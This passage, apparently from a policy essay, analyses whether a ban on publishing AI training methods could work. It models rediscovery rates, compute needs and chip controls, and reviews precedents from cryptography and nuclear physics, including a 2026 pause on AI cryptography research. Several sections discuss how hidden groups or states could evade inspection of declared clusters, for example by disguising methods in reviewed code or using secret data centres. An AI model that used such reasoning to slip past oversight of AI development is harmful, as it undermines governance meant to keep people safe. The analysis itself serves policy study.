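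If r is 2 percent, 100 groups take half a year on average to rediscover a method. If a ban reduces them to 5, the average wait rises to ten years. A 95 percent cut is ambitious but within the range Scher guesses for a ban, with research effort falling to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If AI agents then make each remaining group ten times as productive, the wait falls to one year.

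| Groups | Speed-up from AI | Expected wait | Chance of discovery within 1 year | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 6 months | 86% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | None | 10 years | 10% | 39% |
| 5 | Twofold | 5 years | 18% | 63% |
| 5 | Tenfold | 1 year | 63% | 99% |

With 5 groups and no AI, the average wait is ten years, but there is still a one in ten chance that somebody finds the method in the first year. Waits vary so widely that historical cases are weak evidence of the underlying rate. On this model, IBM's 16-year secret is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with an average wait of between about 4 and 630 years.

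The ten-year estimate also applies to one particular method. If there are ten undiscovered methods, each of them dangerous, and work on one does not slow work on the others, 5 groups find the first in about a year. This is a serious problem for someone who fears a single breakthrough. It matters less to someone who worries about the combined effect of many small improvements, because cutting the number of groups to a twentieth still cuts the total rate of discovery to a twentieth.

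### Where the model goes wrong

Real groups have different rates of rediscovery, and these rates add up, so the expected wait depends on which groups a ban stops. Suppose 5 of the 100 groups each have a 20 percent annual rate and the other 95 have rates of about 1 percent, which gives the same half-year wait as before. If a ban stops everyone except the 5 strongest, the expected wait is only one year. If it leaves 5 of the weak ones, the wait is 19 years. Leading companies are easy to find and have a lot to lose, so a ban is more likely to stop the strong groups and leave weak ones. A government that secretly hired the best researchers would instead keep the strongest at work.

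Groups are also less independent than the formula assumes. Researchers read the same papers, follow the same fashions and often try the same things in the same month. They therefore rediscover a fashionable idea faster than the model predicts. A hundred groups may make only two or three real attempts at an unfashionable one.

The rate r rises when people learn that something is possible, as they did with o1, and when hardware gets cheaper. It falls as the easy ideas run out.

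The most important omission is that discoveries build on one another, and a publication ban stops groups from sharing intermediate steps. Suppose a method requires two steps in order, and each of m groups finds each step at a rate r of 2 percent a year. If the groups publish, they can all start on the second step as soon as one of them finds the first, so the expected wait is 2/(mr) years. If they work in secret, a single group has to find both steps itself.

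| | Groups publish the first step | Groups work in secret |
|---|---|---|
| 100 groups | 1 year | 6.6 years |
| 5 groups | 20 years | 35 years |

With 100 groups, secrecy alone makes the wait more than six times as long, even if all of them keep working. Combining secrecy with fewer groups lengthens the wait from one year to 35. More steps would widen the gap further. This delay is probably the best argument that a publication ban does something useful despite rediscovery. It also fits Ogburn and Thomas's account, since a ban on new papers would cut off the earlier ideas that make a discovery likely.

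But the benefit would arrive late, because when a ban starts, researchers already have decades of published work, including first steps that nobody has followed up. They would keep finding methods one step away from that work at the rate in the simple model. In practice, groups would also share some results through friends and former colleagues, so the actual wait would fall between those in the two columns.

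### AI systems as discoverers

All of these counts include only people, but AI systems already do a good deal of AI research on their own, at least in small pieces. OpenAI estimated in November 2026 that its agents finished, without human intervention, 46 percent of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success rates ranged from 79 percent for watching training runs for problems to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise could come from better delegation, since its researchers may have changed what they hand over.

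Completing a task that somebody else has chosen and described is different from making a discovery. Tests of whether AI can reproduce a published method have the same limitation, because the system is told which idea to build. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, says that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

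There are signs that this is changing. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) describes interviews that OpenAI conducted with its researchers for the November report. The researchers credited humans with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. At Anthropic, Claude led 26 percent of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude counted as leading when it completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. These figures rely partly on Claude's own ratings.

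The clearest examples of discovery come from mathematics and the theory of algorithms. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large set of results from an internal model. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes some of these results, including algorithms that multiply integers and compute the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, in very slightly fewer than n log n steps. Experts had widely believed that nobody could beat that bound for multiplication. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three other manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen. So an AI system can find methods that specialists had missed for decades, but people then have to do a lot of checking.

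An algorithm of this kind is easier to search for than a better way to train a language model. A proof settles whether the algorithm works, and a computer can often check the proof, so a system can try many ideas with little computation and discard the bad ones. Researchers have to test a training method in experiments, and success in a small experiment may not carry over to a large model. Theoretical results about training fall in between. In one of the case studies of "independent rediscovery" that OpenAI published in 2025, GPT-5 was given the first version of a paper on gradient descent, the basic procedure for adjusting a model's weights, and proved a stronger result than the paper's. In the paper's second version, humans had already proved an even stronger one. OpenAI chose these cases as illustrations, so they do not show how often the model succeeds.

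The tenfold speed-up in the waiting-time model is well above what anyone has measured. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 with the choice of analysis and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

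Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, reached a similar figure by a different method. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the code was of similar quality, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of a researcher there. Some of his colleagues disagree. Neither figure directly measures how often researchers have new ideas, but a twofold speed-up currently has better support than a tenfold one. In the model, a twofold speed-up would cut the wait for 5 groups from ten years to five.

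The gain for a small illegal group could be larger or smaller than at Anthropic. The group would have few people, so each capable agent would add proportionally more. But it would also have fewer chips to run agents and experiments on, and perhaps only an older model that someone had downloaded before the ban. At OpenAI, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October. If agent time were as useful as human time, that alone would make a research team almost seven times as productive. The acceleration measured at Anthropic was much smaller, which suggests that agent time is less useful than human time, or that something else, such as compute, is limiting research.

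AI also changes what counts as a separate group. A thousand copies of one model have the same training and may all miss the same idea, so they could add much less variety than a thousand people. The other copies can probably also find any idea that one copy finds easily. If a company's agents discover a method, a rival using the same or a similar model may soon find it by asking similar questions. This may already be happening in cryptography, where Anthropic and OpenAI said in December 2026 that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Secrecy would then delay rivals less for methods that AI systems find than for methods that required a person's unusual insight.

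Scher's estimate of tens of thousands of relevant researchers holds only while humans do most of the research. Once AI systems do most of it, a government would have to estimate m from the number of chips instead of the number of experts.

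## The computing power needed to test an idea

Researchers have to test a new training method because theory is too weak to predict how it will affect a large neural network. It is also hard to predict the combined effect of improvements that work separately. Gundlach and colleagues found a combined gain of a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the individual gains they measured gives 21.7.

Experiments run on chips, which are physical objects that a government can look for. Controls on chips would stop most forbidden research without any law on publishing if testing an idea took thousands of chips, but they would hardly matter if it took one laptop. The actual requirement lies between these extremes and varies by method.

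### How much compute past discoveries used

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) was the first attempt to measure how much computing power is needed to test an idea. Barnett chose two openly released models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and three earlier models that they built on, because their developers had explained the training in detail. Barnett found 36 innovations in their reports on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total FLOP used for all the models in the original paper's experiments and recorded how fast the researchers' hardware was.

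The transformer's inventors used one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Their experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total. One H100 running at half its peak speed could repeat them all in about a day.

Barnett then found that about half of the 36 innovations would have fit under a limit of 8 H100s, and about half under a limit of roughly 10^21 FLOP, the amount used to train OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. Nine needed almost no FLOP because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, which could be checked without training a whole model. Some of the nine still needed many chips for a short time. Testing ZeRO, a way of spreading training across chips, took hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

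The MIRI draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, twice Barnett's hardware limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s can perform 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, so 10^21 FLOP would take about 18 hours. The cluster could run about 500 projects of that size in a year. Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failures. But even if nine ideas in ten failed and each failure used as much compute as a success, one unmonitored cluster could support 50 successful projects a year.

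These numbers probably understate the computing power that present research needs, because Barnett's list includes papers that are nearly a decade old. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the FLOP required grew about 2.5-fold a year, and hardware capacity across the list grew about 2.1-fold. Barnett projected that the typical innovation would use 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s by 2028. At the same growth rates, the figures for 2025 would be about 6 × 10^22 FLOP and 100 H100s. A 16-chip cluster would need about six weeks to repeat that work, which is a serious but not prohibitive obstacle.

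Researchers tend to use whatever compute they have, so past use doesn't show how much they needed. Barnett expects that, under a strict limit, they would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier, and look for different kinds of methods.

### What small experiments can miss

Small tests can favor ideas that stop helping at larger scale. They can also lead researchers to dismiss a method that looks mediocre in a small model but would be very valuable in a large one.

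To see how the transformer's advantage changes with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, all with fewer than 30 million weights, and measured how quickly the error fell as compute increased. Suppose that the error above an unavoidable minimum is ℓ = a/C^α for an LSTM trained with compute C, and ℓ = b/C^β for a transformer. The ratio of the compute each needs to reach the same error is

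LSTM compute / transformer compute = (a/ℓ)^(1/α) / (b/ℓ)^(1/β).

If β is larger than α, this ratio grows as ℓ shrinks, so the transformer's advantage increases with model quality. In the experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy target and 29 times at a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute typical of notable models gives an advantage of about 77-fold for 2017 and, even for an early version of the transformer, 352-fold for 2023. The exact figures depend heavily on α and β.

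The other innovation whose benefit grew with scale was a better way to divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI concluded that developers should mostly make their models bigger. DeepMind showed in 2022 that model size and data should grow together. The two rules give similar results for small models but diverge for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction had made training 3.7 times as efficient by 2023. The original mistake came partly from experiments on small models.

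By contrast, the refinements to the transformer after 2017 helped by about the same factor at every size tested. A hidden group could find methods like these with a few chips. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute would make methods that help more at larger scales both harder to find and less useful. Josephson (2025) similarly reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate.

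But a method that is most valuable at large scale can still look good at small scale. The transformer is the best example. Its inventors found it with eight modest chips, and it clearly beat the LSTM even in Gundlach and colleagues' small tests. A limit of 16 H100s would not have prevented its discovery, though it might have kept people from learning how valuable it is at large scale.

Better experimental technique could also make small tests more informative. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have drawn wrong conclusions from small models mainly because they did not tune them carefully enough. A small model is very sensitive to its hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that a person chooses before training. Lourie and colleagues found an accurate relation between size and error when they tried 256 combinations of settings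 at each size, but could not find a reliable one with 4 or 16. Their smallest models had 4 million weights and each trained in under an hour on a single chip, so 16 chips could complete all 256 runs at that size in less than a day.

Lourie and colleagues then used this approach to settle where to put a transformer's normalization layers, which keep its numbers in a stable range, a question that had once taken the field years. They already knew the accepted answer, so this was an easier test than finding something new. They warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate to large models, and that research on training data probably needs different techniques. Still, the result suggests that a patient group with little hardware could learn more than past practice implies.

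### The dispute over compute as a bottleneck

Economists and AI researchers have debated whether AI systems that automate AI research could speed it up dramatically without more chips. If research needs experiments as well as ideas, having many more ideas would not help much once all the chips were in use. A government could use the same reasoning to estimate how much research it would stop by taking chips away.

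Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, states the problem with a standard formula from economics. If K is research compute, L is the work of human and AI researchers, and both equal 1 today, the pace of progress is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The number ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. When ρ is positive, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but when it is negative, the scarcer input limits Y. For example, if ρ is −0.2 and L grows without limit while K stays at 1, the L term falls to zero and Y approaches (½)^(−5), or 32 times today's pace. At −0.4, a typical value for manufacturing, the limit is about 6 times today's pace.

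Davidson thinks the right value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, which would allow a very large acceleration before compute became the limit. One reason is that better algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. Skeptics reply that the useful experiments are close in size to the largest training runs, so they need more compute as those runs grow. Davidson answers that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the world's chips could support fewer such experiments each year.

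Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily compute and researchers can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the ratio of compute to staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ), depended on the model. It was 2.58 when they counted total research compute, so compute and researchers could easily replace each other. It was −0.10 when they counted experiments near the size of the largest models. That is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all.

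Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so there was almost no variation from which to estimate the second model. Lourie and colleagues cite newer estimates in which experiments used more compute than the final training run.

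Later work has not settled the dispute. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found that allowing for compute bottlenecks cuts the estimated returns to research effort by about a factor of three, enough to make progress fade rather than accelerate. They called for direct tests, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, still describes the evidence as mixed and says more data are needed.

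A government can plan around some of this uncertainty. Suppose chip controls cut research compute to 1 percent of its present level, and a ban cuts the work of researchers to 5 percent. Davidson's formula gives these results:

| How well compute and researchers replace each other | Pace with chip controls only | Pace with a research ban only | Pace with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily (elasticity 2.58) | 35% | 41% | 3% |
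| Moderately (ρ = 0) | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Less well (ρ = −0.2) | 6% | 18% | 2% |
| Not at all | 1% | 5% | 1% |

The outcome depends heavily on the disputed number if only one of the two policies is in place, but with both, progress falls to between 1 and 3 percent of today's pace in every row. These figures are only illustrative, because the cuts are assumptions and, as Davidson warns, economists have tested the formula only over much smaller changes. If AI systems do most of the research, chip controls would also reduce L, since those systems run on chips.

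The dispute also concerns companies whose largest models keep growing. Under a halt, the largest legal training run would stop at 10^24 FLOP, and a hidden group might aim for a model that needs only 10^22. An experiment using 1 percent of that compute takes 16 H100s less than two hours. Compute is therefore a weaker bottleneck for a group trying to improve small models than for a company trying to build the next frontier model.

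### Chip controls without a publication ban

If chip controls can slow research this much, a government might prefer to leave publishing alone and avoid the problems of judging papers and punishing speech. Gundlach and colleagues' results support this position.

Barnett nevertheless concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, partly because publication lets many small groups combine their results. DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett identified in DeepSeek-V3, and it could use the other twelve because outsiders had published them. Barnett suspects that this count overstates DeepSeek's share, because developers tend to cite their own work.

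Under chip controls alone, thousands of university groups could each test ideas on 16 chips and post the results. No group would break the rules, but together they could keep lowering the compute needed for a dangerous model until someone could train one below the thresholds. Governments could respond by lowering the thresholds, and Scher and colleagues suggest that a threshold of 8 H100-equivalents might eventually be necessary. But smaller clusters are harder to find, and lower thresholds would affect more people who use their hardware for ordinary purposes.

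Chip controls are a good substitute for a publication ban only if future progress depends on scale as much as past progress did. They might also be enough for a short pause, because small improvements would have little time to add up.

### Small hidden experiments and large monitored clusters

The opposite argument is that any ban is hopeless because experiments need so little computing power. Scher concedes that clusters of the size in Barnett's study are "small enough to be effectively undetectable." A determined group with half a million dollars could probably buy 16 H100s and test forbidden ideas for years.

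The group would then need to use what it found. If a method only helps in a large training run, the group needs a large cluster, and under the MIRI draft nearly all large clusters would be in declared facilities. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would have to submit all its training code and data, along with an estimate of the compute. On-site inspectors from the United States and China would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and either country could refuse permission. During the run, the developer could make only small changes approved in advance, and would have to hand over copies of the partly trained model on request.

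The group could try to disguise the method, since an unfamiliar optimizer in the code would reveal what it was doing. But some methods that look promising in small tests fail at scale, so the group would probably have to try several at scale to find one that worked. If reviewers had an independent 50 percent chance of noticing each attempt, they would notice at least one of five attempts 97 percent of the time.

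This review would miss some improvements. The 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data changed only two numbers, so a developer could have adopted it using only approved methods. Better training data could also get past the reviewers. Scher says that such improvements may be difficult to detect and even to define. The review therefore works best against new architectures, optimizers and objectives, which can be recognized in code.

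The larger gap is a hidden cluster that is not small. The next table combines Scher and colleagues' judgments about detection with their assumptions about chip speed.

| Hidden H100s | How hard they are to find | Time for 10^21 FLOP | Time for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Very difficult | 18 hours | 2 years |
| 100 | Difficult | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 17 minutes | 12 days |
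| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 2 minutes | 1 day |

A group with 16 chips would need two years to reach the draft's absolute limit on training, so it has a strong reason to seek a monitored cluster. A group with 1,000 chips could pass that limit in less than two weeks without anyone's permission. Few private groups could buy and hide that many chips, but a government could. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem in verifying a research ban, partly because they could also run AI systems that do the research.

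In the middle case, academics, small companies and rogue employees could discover a method but not easily use it at scale. A state that had hidden chips before the agreement began would be much less constrained.

### If a new approach needs little compute

All of this assumes that dangerous AI will still need much more compute than the experiments that lead to it, which might not be true of approaches outside today's machine learning. Scher and colleagues mention possibilities such as systems modeled on the brain, fast genetic algorithms (which improve programs by variation and selection), and older forms of AI based on explicit rules. They concede that their agreement would not be robust if such an approach succeeded.

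Suppose someone found a way to build a dangerous system with 10^21 FLOP. Sixteen unmonitored chips could train it in 18 hours, and one chip in less than two weeks. The inventor would never need a large cluster, so no inspector would review the code. The experiment that showed the idea worked might itself produce the dangerous system.

The MIRI draft lets its Director-General change the thresholds immediately for 30 days if inaction would pose a security risk, but somebody would first have to report the discovery. Publication would also become more dangerous, because readers could use the method on hardware they already owned. Stopping the method from spreading would depend almost entirely on finding the people who knew about it and persuading or forcing them to keep quiet.

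## Earlier attempts to suppress technical ideas

Governments have tried to suppress technical ideas before, and scientists have sometimes tried to do so among themselves. The closest precedent for a publication ban comes from cryptography, the design and breaking of codes. Its methods are mathematical, many fit on a page, and anyone with an ordinary computer can use them. Nuclear physics and influenza research are less similar, but people in both fields tried to hold back particular papers, and the outcomes of those attempts are fairly well known.

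### Secrecy orders and voluntary review

Until the mid-1970s, the US government rarely needed to suppress academic cryptography because there was little of it. Most experts worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, or for a few companies. Then researchers at Stanford and MIT published the public-key methods that Britain's GCHQ had been keeping secret.

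In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to an engineering society as a private citizen, warning that an upcoming symposium might violate arms export rules. The symposium went ahead, but Stanford's lawyers worried about the students due to speak, so Martin Hellman presented the students' papers while they stood silently beside him. The letter also led MIT to hold back copies of its public-key paper for several months while lawyers studied the rules. MIT then mailed the paper to the thousands of people who had asked for it.

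The government also had firmer legal authority over patent applications. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can forbid an applicant to disclose an invention if a defense agency considers disclosure dangerous, and violators risk up to two years in prison. In the spring of 1978, one such order went to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device, and another to Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle, who had designed a cheap voice scrambler. Davida and Nicolai took their cases to the press, and Davida's chancellor protested. Officials lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October.

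Secrecy orders had a large gap because they applied only to people who sought a patent. Researchers who published without applying never came to the patent office's attention. In 1987 the US Army obtained an order against three Israeli researchers who had already lectured abroad on the invention, and officials soon withdrew the order.

Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, wanted a law that would let the agency review cryptography papers before publication. He settled for a voluntary scheme in which authors would send their papers to the agency, which could ask for changes, and the authors could refuse. A panel of academics and an NSA lawyer endorsed the scheme in February 1981, with Davida dissenting.

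Researchers sent in a few hundred papers under the scheme during the 1980s, and the NSA seems to have objected to only a handful. In one case, in 1989, the agency asked Xerox not to publish its employee Ralph Merkle's paper on fast encryption in software, and Xerox agreed. But John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, got a copy from one of the paper's reviewers and posted it on the internet.

The low number of objections may mean that few of the papers were dangerous. It may also reflect the fact that any censor who objects to an idea reveals to the author, and anyone she talks to, that the idea is important. Researchers who expected an objection could also decline to submit. The NSA got an early look at the field, but a publication ban would need much more than that.

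### Export controls and the code in books

The government had more success restricting encryption products. US law classed encryption as a munition, so companies needed a license to export it. From 1992, officials readily approved mass-market software if its keys were at most 40 bits long. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, 40-bit keys. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, found a 40-bit key in eight days by trying keys on about 120 workstations and two larger computers. The 128-bit keys available to American customers would have taken him 2^88, or about 3 × 10^26, times as long.

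Officials later allowed 56-bit keys, which are 65,536 times as hard to guess as 40-bit keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

US export controls did not keep strong encryption inside the country. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in June 1991, and people abroad had it within days. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charges. The rules also treated the same text differently on paper and on disk. The State Department let Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* leave the country but refused permission for a floppy disk containing the book's source code. In 1997, PGP's developers used this difference to export a new version legally by printing its source code in a set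 of books with more than 6,000 pages. Volunteers in Europe then spent over 1,000 hours scanning and correcting the pages until the program worked.

Foreign programmers wrote their own encryption software. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

The government also tried to steer the market. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, which would have encrypted calls while government agencies held the keys. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) reports that companies and security researchers opposed the chip, the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually abandoned the proposal.

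In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export retail encryption of almost any strength after a single review, and let programmers post open source code after notifying the government. American companies had been losing sales to foreign rivals, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein was challenging the export restrictions in court.

The export rules did not stop ideas about encryption from spreading wherever people wanted them, and people often cite this history as proof that nobody can control mathematics. But large companies obeyed the rules for most of a decade, which left millions of ordinary users abroad with weak encryption. In 2015, researchers found that many web servers still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick browsers into using them.

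Who can misuse a method determines which half of this history matters more for machine learning. One person with a home computer could get the full benefit of PGP, so each leaked copy was a complete failure of control. A method for training frontier models mainly benefits organizations with many chips, which are large companies like those that obeyed the export rules. A ban would become harder to enforce as the number of chips needed fell.

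### The cryptography pause of 2026

In 2026 the US government again tried to hold back cryptographic research, this time at AI companies. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

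The administration asked AI companies to pause their cryptography research. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, cites anonymous sources who said that Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October, that Google's work nearly stopped in November, and that OpenAI had paused too. VandeHei, however, thought it unclear whether every company had complied. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) cites the New York Times as reporting that the NSA wanted any remaining work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency.

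Anthropic withheld findings about encryption in current use, but on November 30 it published papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the newest encryption standards. Those standards are called post-quantum because they are meant to withstand quantum computers. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reported that the results only slightly weakened the mathematics behind two standards. The published attack is theoretical because it would need a quantum computer of "astronomical proportions," according to *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026).

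On December 2, the NSA and two other US agencies officially acknowledged the withheld findings, announcing that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the NSA did not say which systems were affected or what the companies had found. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to switch to post-quantum encryption faster, and eight large technology companies endorsed the call.

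Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some encryption that protects the internet. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

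Meanwhile, the NSA was considering more lasting rules. According to Geo News, these might require government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limit commercial use of AI in this area, and let the NSA see significant findings first. As of December 7, Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them.

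#### The argument over the pause

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. On a podcast, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how the work proceeds and who sees what, and when.

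People on both sides noticed that the dispute over the pause resembles the one over a machine learning ban. Nate Soares, MIRI's president and a supporter of such a ban, commented, "So it turns out that we can regulate math." Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, agreed that governments can largely ban this kind of mathematics in practice, but thought the pause would gain only a few months to a year or two. The investor Nic Carter expected openly released Chinese models to make the same discoveries six to nine months later, while Mowshowitz guessed about twelve.

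These estimates weaken Soghoian's objection. He is probably right that the United States cannot keep such findings to itself forever, but it may not need to, because a weakness in old encryption loses most of its value once people stop using that encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems off it in the first half of 2027, and a delay of nine to twelve months would give them enough time. It would not be long enough for the many organizations that will move much more slowly, nor would it protect the encrypted data that, as Castro notes, adversaries are already collecting.

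Machine learning has no equivalent of this migration, because no update can make a better training method harmless. A pause in cryptography can succeed if it lasts until a known task is finished, but a ban on machine learning methods would have to last until people knew how to make superintelligence safe, or indefinitely.

Critics also worry about harm to defenders. Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing discovery, since adversaries may find the same weaknesses anyway. Altman acknowledged that people who design new ciphers have to look for attacks on them, and that those attacks may also work on older ciphers. Castro adds that the NSA has a poor record. After the Snowden disclosures of 2013 showed that the NSA had secretly influenced a standard for generating keys, the US standards agency withdrew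 the algorithm and many people trusted the government less. An agency needs that trust if it depends on researchers to report their own discoveries.

The clearance proposal shows how hard it is to apply state secrecy to private science. One Reuters source said that the government might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers, who could then no longer read their own research. AI companies employ many foreign experts and would have to seek exemptions for them or take them off the research.

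#### What the months of silence show

The government got at least two rival companies, and apparently three, to stop a promising line of research, with no public sign of a new law. As of December 7, nobody had published the withheld methods. The case shows that AI companies can keep quiet about an important mathematical discovery.

But a few months of secrecy is only weak evidence that leaks are rare. Suppose the companies kept the secret for five months and leaks occur at a constant average rate. The chance of no leak in that time is e^(−5/12), or 66 percent, if leaks average one a year, and 96 percent if they average one every ten years. Someone who initially thought these two rates equally likely should now give the lower rate only about a 59 percent chance.

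The silence was also incomplete, because rumors that AI companies were withholding discoveries circulated before any official spoke. Zvi's earlier post *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026) attributes much of the early talk to a misreading of Scott Aaronson, who had only predicted that the companies were holding back "bombshells." The rumors therefore don't prove that anyone leaked, but they also don't suggest that outsiders couldn't have guessed the secret.

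The official warnings then gave rivals useful hints. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing whose details it could not share. He also told organizations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common kinds of encryption, could be at risk (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). The joint statement ruled out a problem with the post-quantum standards. A rival laboratory could therefore learn roughly where to search and that an AI model had succeeded there. The government could hardly have avoided this, because people will not replace their encryption without being told which kind to replace.

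Two companies also found weaknesses separately, apparently within a fairly short period. It is not publicly known whether they found the same ones. If they did, a third company with a similarly strong model could probably find them too. The pause did nothing to stop companies from training stronger models, and Mowshowitz points out that cryptography gets easier to attack as long as AI in general keeps improving.

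The companies had good reasons to cooperate. They rely on encryption themselves, and they lost little revenue by stopping. A ban on better training methods would require them to give up their main source of competitive advantage, so their behavior in 2026 is only weak evidence of how they would respond to one.

### Nuclear physics before and during the war

Physicists tried to censor themselves twice in about a year, with very different results. After German chemists discovered in December 1938 that uranium nuclei can split, physicists urgently needed to know how many neutrons each split releases. If enough of those neutrons split other nuclei, the reaction would sustain itself, and a bomb might be possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw this at once, and in February 1939 he began asking colleagues not to publish their neutron measurements.

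Szilard persuaded the few relevant physicists in the United States, including Enrico Fermi, to withhold their results, but he could not persuade Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris. The Paris team doubted that everyone would comply, and in April it published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission in *Nature*. That ended the plan, and the physicists in New York published too. Within days, physicists in Germany had written to officials about the possible uses of a chain reaction, and the army and the education ministry began to take an interest.

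The second attempt began in 1940. In June, two physicists at Berkeley published their discovery of element 93, a step toward plutonium, and British scientists protested that the paper would help Germany. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organized a committee to which American journal editors sent papers on uranium. The committee asked authors to delay publication, and they nearly always agreed. *Physical Review* printed the withheld plutonium papers in 1946 and included the 1941 dates when it had received them, so their authors kept the credit.

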